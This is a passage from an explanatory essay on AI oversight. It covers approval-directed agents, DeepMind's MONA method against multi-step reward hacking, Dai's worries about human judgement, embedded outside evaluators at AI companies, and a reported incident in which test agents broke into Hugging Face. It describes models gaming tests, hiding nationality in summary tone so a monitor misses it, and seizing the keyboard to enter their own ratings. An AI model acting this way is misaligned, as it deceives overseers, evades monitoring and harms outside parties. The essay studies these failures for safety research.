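Hugh can also make mistakes, and an agent looking for high ratings may find actions that he approves of only because he misunderstands them. Christiano's answer was to apply the same rule inside the agent. Arthur would search for such actions only if Hugh approved of that search, and Hugh wouldn't. But Christiano wasn't sure anyone could build an intelligent agent without some part of it pursuing goals of its own, and he said this was probably the most important question to follow up. He also warned that an agent trained to earn approval in test cases might not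 keep seeking it in other situations.

### Training on foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) later turned a related idea into a training method in *MONA*. They focused on preventing multi-step reward hacking. In reward hacking, a system earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. In the multi-step kind, it takes two or more steps to earn the reward, and no single step would be enough. An early step can look harmless, so an overseer may not realise that it prepares for a hack.

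MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action for its own reward plus all the rewards expected to follow:

ordinary training: maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ the reward for the next, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. MONA drops the later rewards and adds the overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be:

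MONA: maximise r₁ + approval₁

The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the step led to. A step that sets up a later hack earns extra credit only if the overseer thinks the step looks useful. The overseer doesn't have to detect the hack, because training no longer passes the hack's reward back to the step that made it possible.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first two, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether a reward affected the training of earlier steps.

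In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model had learned to exploit this. Asked to write a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA-trained model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward during training but did better on tests the researchers had held back. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. They acknowledge that the instruction probably affected what it learned.

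In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only its summary. The researchers had invented the applications so that the "correct" decision was always to approve Welsh applicants and reject English ones, which matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

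With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4, which meant it was using nationality. Yet a monitoring program checking the summaries for references to nationality found almost none. The model had learned to convey nationality through its tone. The summary for one Welsh applicant, who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, cited a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary became a warning that the same figures left very little disposable income. The MONA-trained model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference to its results.

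In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it. Ordinary training still taught it to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality. If so, a model can learn to hide its reasons even when nobody punishes it for stating them.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a simple game on a four-by-four grid. An agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. By first pushing a box into the camera's line of sight, the agent could get both boxes into the hole and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final figures from the original researchers' data for agents built on neural networks:

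| | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box, as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA had succeeded only because its agents never discovered that they could block the camera. They started with an agent that always blocked it, and after training with MONA, it stopped.

The tests support the claim that MONA can remove the reward for a multi-step hack. They provide less evidence about large projects, because the language-model tasks had only two steps each and the researchers designed every setting to contain a known hack. In Camera Dropbox, the approval also came from a program that could already play as intended.

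### What the approval is based on

MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on what happens after a step. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan setting by replacing the overseer's judgement with a trial run. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and approval depended on whether that decision was correct. The model being trained soon learned to hint at nationality again, because the copy responded to the hints.

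They describe a range of ways to decide on approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| What the overseer does | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help them finish the task themselves | Rejects useful steps that the overseer couldn't build on |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the AI continues | Rewards steps only if the overseer can see why they help |
| Asks better forecasters, such as a prediction market | The forecasters may foresee a hack's high reward without saying that it is a hack |
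| Finishes the task personally and uses the result | The AI may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the AI finish in a simulation | Has most of the problems of ordinary training |
| Lets the AI finish for real | Is the same as ordinary training |

A real overseer will also make mistakes, and a trained model will probably have to supply most of the approvals. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox. He trained one classifier to estimate how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour and another to do the same for hacking, then subtracted the second estimate from the first to get the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time.

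This result is hard to interpret because Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. He attributes its low success rate to insufficient training, and an agent that usually fails at the task has also had little chance to learn a hack. His classifiers also learned from examples labelled as hacking, and such labels won't exist for hacks that nobody can recognise.

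### What the short horizon costs

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in their second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it badly, so a system trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. Go has an exact definition of winning, so the surprising move could only help or hurt AlphaGo's chances of winning. In a task with a flawed reward, a surprising step that scores well might be a discovery or a hack, and MONA discourages both.

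MONA can still produce an agent better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each step, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. If the approval measures how well the best possible agent would do, the trained agent does as well as any agent can. The proofs assume perfect training and accurate approvals, which real overseers can't provide.

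A developer can also compromise by training each step on rewards from the next few steps. In Camera Dropbox, looking further ahead helped agents when the approval was inaccurate, but looking too far ahead brought the hacking back.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because the harm those systems could do was limited and monitoring could catch much of it. MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Sycophancy is another example, because a single flattering reply can earn a high rating. Developers can make the steps smaller so that each is easier to judge, but every extra step needs another approval, and a very capable system might do serious damage even in a short step.

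### When the overseer's own judgment fails

These methods make a system behave as an overseer would want, so they are only as good as the overseer's judgement. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has argued that this judgement may fail much as a machine-learning model does. The Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page lists two of his posts from around 2018 on these "human safety problems".

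A machine-learning model often performs well only on data similar to its training examples, and it may also fail on adversarial examples. Dai suspects that people, too, judge sensibly only within a small and poorly defined range of situations. An AI that was sincerely trying to help could take them outside that range by giving them power faster than their moral ideas could adapt, or by inventing entertainment they couldn't resist. Its search for what people most wanted might in effect be a search for inputs on which their judgement fails.

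Dai's other concern is deliberate manipulation by AI systems that serve someone else. Attackers can easily measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the desired view. A defence is harder to train because it must distinguish manipulation from useful information and honest argument. Cutting a person off from all outside contact would protect them from manipulation but also stop them from learning.

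One reply was that people, unlike image classifiers, can reason explicitly and notice when they are in an unfamiliar situation. Dai accepted that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, but doubted that these checks would hold against a powerful system searching for arguments that get past both. Cults and conspiracy theories suggest that human persuaders sometimes already get past both.

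Another reply was that instinct is more trustworthy than reflection. If someone's grand theory of society implies that killing a class of people would bring about a golden age, a gut feeling that mass killing is wrong is a useful safeguard. Dai answered that instincts also come from a narrow range of experience. He imagined a computer game in which apparently sentient creatures evolve by accident. Few people would have a reliable instinct about whether it was acceptable for the player to switch the game off after saving a copy, or whether it mattered that an identical game was running elsewhere.

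Christiano agreed that some situations make people judge badly and that careful deliberation is difficult. He disagreed mildly about how much current effort the problem deserved, and thought his own time was better spent on getting AI systems to try to do what people want. He also distinguished the people who train a system from its users. Developers can train the first group and design around their remaining weaknesses, but they can't replace the users, whose wishes the system is supposed to serve. Users would need other protection, such as AI that helps them work out what they want or default settings that make manipulation less likely.

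Dai argues by analogy with machine learning, and nobody in the exchange offers a measurement of how quickly human judgement deteriorates in unfamiliar conditions. People have also coped with environments very different from their ancestors'. But his concern doesn't require judgement to fail everywhere, because a system that considers many possible actions needs to find only one that its overseer would wrongly approve.

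### Winning approval by changing the approver

A system can also gain approval by changing the person who gives it. Suppose an overseer approves 60% of an assistant's proposals, and each approval is worth one point. The assistant could start a series of 100 proposals with a flattering one that has only a 50% chance of approval but raises the chance for each of the other 99 to 80%. Ordinary reinforcement learning that counts all later rewards in full favours the flattery, because on average it loses 0.1 points on the first proposal and gains 19.8 on the rest. MONA trains the first step only on its own approval, so it counts only the 0.1-point loss.

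MONA removes the reward for influencing later approvals, but the agent can still influence them. If the overseer liked the flattering proposal and approved it 70% of the time, MONA would reinforce it for that approval alone, and the overseer would still become more lenient. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step, for instance by making a rater believe the step will turn out well. They note that letting the agent explain its proposals before the overseer rates them can make this worse.

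Approval-directed agents have a different weakness if they learn from ratings that Hugh types in after each action. Arthur would learn, correctly, that an action's approval is whatever number ends up in the record. Suppose Arthur expects that if it seized the keyboard, it would enter a perfect score. Seizing the keyboard then has the highest predicted rating, so Arthur does it and enters the score, which makes the prediction true. Christiano expected Arthur not to try to manipulate the ratings, but he acknowledged that its predictions depend on what it expects itself to do. One safeguard is to make each action too small to complete a takeover, so that Hugh can respond to the first step.

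Another approach is to base approval on the person as they were before the system influenced them. Farquhar and colleagues compare MONA with an earlier design for content-recommendation software by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Such software can get more clicks by shifting its users' opinions. In Everitt's design, the software is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so changing those opinions does not increase its reward.

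Decoupled approval separates the action that the system carries out from the one that the overseer rates. If the system tampers with the ratings, the inflated score goes to whichever action the overseer happens to be rating, so the act of tampering gains no advantage over other actions. The method doesn't help if the tampering favours particular actions whenever the overseer rates them.

A fixed model of a person's opinions goes out of date because it doesn't reflect later changes of mind, whether the reasons for them are good or bad. In the counterfactual loop, the predicted answers do change as circumstances change. Christiano counts this as an advantage, but the answers would also change if the system had manipulated the person.

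Dai suggested having the AI answer to idealised people, such as simulated humans living in a safe and familiar environment where nobody could manipulate them. Simulating them would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would learn from real people in the meantime and treat their views as evidence of what the idealised people would say. If the real people were later corrupted, the AI could stop relying on them.

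Critics questioned whether people who had lived only in safe surroundings could judge situations they had never experienced. Christiano replied that they could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their judgement. But they might work out that they were in a simulation and start to care less about the real world. And if the AI could overrule living people whenever it concluded that they were corrupted, nobody could correct that conclusion if it was wrong.

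Christiano's approval-directed agents need a much less ambitious idealisation. He proposed predicting what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. Hugh's values would have little time to drift, and researchers could test the prediction by giving the real Hugh an afternoon to decide.

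## Staff and outside evaluators inside AI companies

Christiano's Hugh can spend an afternoon judging an AI's decision only if someone, normally the company that built the AI, gives him the job. The company also chooses which models to train, which tests they must pass and when to release them. Even careful raters and attentive users can do little about those choices. The company therefore needs overseers too, and the people best placed to check it work inside it. Most are its own staff, but since the autumn of 2026 a few have been outsiders with desks and laptops there.

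### What AI does and what people still decide

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. A September post on measuring the pace of AI development reported that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, with people supervising, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that people still set its research priorities. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in over half of the intern's successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

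Outsiders can't easily check these numbers. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on automated research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the survey's sample and questions were too weak to show much about the overall risk.

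The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of who controls the result. Engineers control a change when they specify it, read it and send it back for revision, but not when they accept it unread. TIME's *How Anthropic Uses Its Own Technology* describes a member of Anthropic's brand team, with very little technical background, who fixed a bug using Claude Code. An engineer still had to review the fix. The value of that review depends on the engineer's skill, which staff have worried about losing. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers, many of whom feared they would get worse at writing and criticising code. At the time, they said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their tasks.

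A much smaller group decides whether a model moves forward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports that a board committee can delay a release over safety concerns.

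### Refusal as a check

Staff without a vote on a release can still refuse to work on it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this kind of refusal has long protected societies against people who try to seize power, because a coup needs soldiers and officials, who can say no. If AI systems could do their work, a small group wouldn't need their consent. The paper's main concerns are systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that nobody can detect, and a few people having sole access to the most capable AI. The head of an AI company could be in a position to arrange all three.

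Suppose a project needs 100 people whom the organiser can't replace, and each has a 3% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 cooperate is under 5%. If AI does most of the work and the project needs only five people, the chance rises to 86%. The real odds would differ because managers can replace some people and colleagues influence each other. To refuse, people also have to know what they are contributing to, and an engineer who sees only one component may not.

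In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because it believed he had misled it. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and he returned. The staff had used their leverage to defeat the body that was supposed to oversee management. At least four employees known for their concern about safety appear not to have signed. Mass refusal protects whatever most of the staff care about, which may be the company's success, especially if they own shares in it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later resigned, said he gave up his shares so that he could criticise OpenAI.

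More recently, staff at the leading AI companies have called for a slowdown. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, who joined 1,385 others in signing a petition that asked the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signers made up 8% to 10% of staff at these companies. By that estimate, most staff did not sign, and those who did kept working.

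Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, let others inspect the systems for hidden loyalties, and spread access to powerful AI among several institutions. Training the AI to refuse would replace some of the protection that human staff provide. But it would depend on the people who train the AI, and they may be planning the coup themselves, which makes the inspections more important.

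*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loss of leverage that nobody plots. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people bargaining power even where their formal rights are weak. As AI takes over the work, institutions have less reason to serve people, much as a government funded by oil revenue can ignore its taxpayers. People might keep their votes while those votes influence less and less. Each decision to replace people with AI could make sense to whoever makes it, so people may never be given an order they would think of refusing.

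The argument is theoretical, and economic usefulness isn't the only source of power. Retired people, for instance, keep their votes and pensions. But they live among workers who expect to retire themselves and whose cooperation the state still needs. Laws and property rights are much less certain to protect a whole population that nobody needed.

Ten engineers who run an AI company's computing cluster may be able to stop a project that a thousand other employees could not, and they keep that power until AI, or someone more willing, can run the cluster in their place. The 26% figure therefore doesn't mean that staff at AI companies have lost a quarter of their leverage.

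### A leash for AI-run companies

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested a way for people to keep some of this control. He expected AI to eventually outperform people at basically all jobs, even if developers managed to make it do what they intended. There would then be strong economic pressure to let AI run companies, and possibly armies and governments, because it would decide faster and be easier to manage.

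Schulman proposed a "leash", under which an AI must ask a person before it takes any consequential action, such as firing someone or making a large payment. The AI would enforce this rule on itself. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks before approving it, not just click once on a permission prompt. The AI might need to teach them the background first and then quiz them. Schulman thought developers could start immediately with small cases, such as an assistant that asks before it spends money or gives a password to another site.

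A quiz would make rubber-stamping harder. But if the same AI teaches the lesson, writes the questions and marks the answers, a person could pass while knowing only the AI's side of the case. Someone other than that AI would have to write at least some of the questions.

Schulman raised two objections to his own idea. He expected a lot of pressure to drop it because it slows things down. He thought the more serious flaw was that regulators might use such rules to keep AI out of jobs it should be doing. For example, he said New York's subway still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

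Human review slows an AI-run company much more when its decisions must be reviewed in sequence than when they can be reviewed in parallel. Suppose the company faces 50 consequential decisions a day, and each takes an hour to explain to a reviewer. If the decisions are independent, seven full-time staff could handle them, a small expense for a large company. If each decision depends on the one before, a day's decisions take more than six working days to review, while a competitor without human review finishes them the same evening.

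Competition already puts pressure on safety work. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without hard constraints, a company can easily talk itself into cutting the work short to stay in the race. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's 2025 rules allow it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall risk doesn't increase. Safety constraints would probably last longer if they applied to every company, but someone would then have to check that companies complied.

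### Finding out a week late

People also have to notice when a system has gone beyond its limits. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, and it moved to contain them.

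OpenAI presumably could have shut its agents down at any point, but it did not know they were attacking anyone. OpenAI says it now monitors every internal use of its leading models that involves tools, and considers training without live internet access the responsible approach.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, then investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They had planned a two-day visit, but the work took six days over three visits, The Indian Express reports. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps, so if they had left after two days, they would have written their report without it. In a separate pilot that summer, the two nonprofits found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production safeguards, according to CNA.

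### The pledges and the first evaluator

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies building the most advanced AI give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* lists the evaluators' tasks as making sure that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and assessing whether its models behave as intended. Amodei also said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same.

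Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company are known as embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and speak directly to employees. Other outside testers have usually seen a model only shortly before its release, when the company may already have used it internally for some time.

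Anthropic published that post on 18 September to announce its first evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for its work, though Anthropic said funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

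On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for independence. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wrote that an evaluator should not belong to an AI company, have other significant business with it, or receive any payment that depends on the findings. The second condition is a problem for Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A damning report on Claude could hurt a business in which the evaluator's parent company has a stake.

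The clearest way to avoid the conflict of interest would have been to choose a firm that wasn't also selling services with Anthropic. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Accenture's defenders can say that Faculty is only one of several evaluators and will also work for Anthropic's competitors. The letter doesn't rule out payment by the company under review, which is how financial auditors are paid.

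Few organisations have both the necessary skills and complete independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives and that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. It accepts free access to models, which it discloses in *Featured Research*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

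### Who edits the report

The terms of publication were harder to settle than payment. In June, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve what METR (2026) published. In September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final text.

Two people told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. The two sides discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said its previous evaluators had controlled their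 own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Disclosure is difficult for AI companies because the details that show why a model is dangerous can also show a competitor how to build it. An evaluator who can't publish those details can at least say that some information has been left out.

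Under an agreement announced on 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing what they cover.

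Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early and more limited, so METR has more access than Faculty, even though Anthropic pays Faculty and not METR.

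Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that bank regulators place permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had about 3,000 employees at the end of 2025, or about 500 for each evaluator, and it has probably grown since.

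Six evaluators can find a common problem by sampling a company's safety records. If they read a random 2% of the records, they have an 87% chance of seeing a problem that appears in 100 of them, but only a 6% chance of seeing one that appears in three. Evaluators do much better when an employee tells them where to look. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

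### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

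Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be dismissed next. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three urged the company to keep its promise on outside evaluators. They feared it would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR.

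According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company said on X that it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the letter's recommendations.

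Both accounts could be partly true, since a person can break a rule about confidential information while doing valuable safety work. OpenAI has not publicly described what the three shared or with whom, so outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was fair. The secrecy also affects oversight, because employees who don't know which conversation got their colleagues fired have a reason to avoid all such conversations, and evaluators then lose the people most likely to point them to a rare problem.

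### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table combines the terms in Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) with those quoted by the blogger thezvi.

| Assessor | What it examines | Paid by OpenAI | A main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Yes | Covers only agreed models, periods and questions |
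| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Yes | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | No | Covers one run, though METR sets its own priorities within it |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | No | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

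METR and Transluce may accept free computing credits. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment, of the company's monitoring.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it can ask Apollo to redact the evidence behind a conclusion. It can't do either just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

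Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to report a manager would therefore have to accept that OpenAI will hear about the contact.

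Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Korbak called Altman's promise of "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

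The critics are right that the evaluators' access is too limited. Anthropic defines an embedded evaluator as one with access comparable to an employee's, but these evaluators need permission to talk to staff, which few employees do. The scope is also narrower than the pledge. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, one of the main tasks in Amodei's proposal. Transluce may come closer in early 2027, when it plans to spend about eight weeks studying how test results inform decisions to release a model. OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour than the company agreed to.

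Even so, the agreements let outsiders examine training data, intermediate versions of models and monitoring records. If Apollo found that training had rewarded deception, the finding would be just as important even though Apollo lacks access to Slack.

### Reporting without a veto

These arrangements improve epistemic access more than the other three conditions for effective oversight. METR's team at Anthropic is much more likely to understand what is going on than someone who receives a finished model over the internet. OpenAI's assessors have good information about narrower questions. At both companies, however, evaluators might not learn about a problem outside their scope or one that staff are afraid to mention.

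How much control evaluators have over their own work depends partly on their workload. Krell expects a six-person team with an employee's access to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents an employee receives, which leaves less for designing its own tests. Short contracts add to the pressure. Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks, so a one-week delay in getting access would use up a sixth of its time.

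Fitting intentions are harder to secure, even without payment, because evaluators who care about safety can still soften a report to protect future investigations. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says evaluators know that their privileged access has drawbacks. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's feedback had led them to remove nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

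Causal power is the weakest of the four. None of the announced terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or block a release. Evaluators can report what they find, but someone else decides what to do. Anthropic said in September that it would keep training and releasing models while evaluators worked, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. OpenAI has paused training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but it made those decisions itself.

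A finding probably has the best chance of leading to a halt if it goes through OpenAI's board. Infobae reports that the board's Safety and Security Committee will see the full reports and can speak to the assessors directly. The committee can also delay a release. Apollo's reports could still come too late to influence a decision made during its four months at OpenAI. Publishing findings is slower and less certain to work, because it depends on customers, investors or lawmakers responding.

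Anthropic's comparison of outside evaluators with bank inspectors is weakest on independence and authority. An inspector works for a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank can't end the inspection by declining to renew a contract. AI companies chose and invited their evaluators. The White House accord that the heads of leading AI companies signed in late September includes independent evaluation among its four measures, but it is voluntary and doesn't say how the reviews should work.

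Giving evaluators a veto would create problems. They can be wrong, they might later work for a competitor, and a company that had to obey its evaluators would have more reason to choose lenient ones. A more modest power would let evaluators require a written answer from the board's committee before a release goes ahead despite their warning. Evaluators would still not make the decision, but there would be a record that the people who did had been warned.
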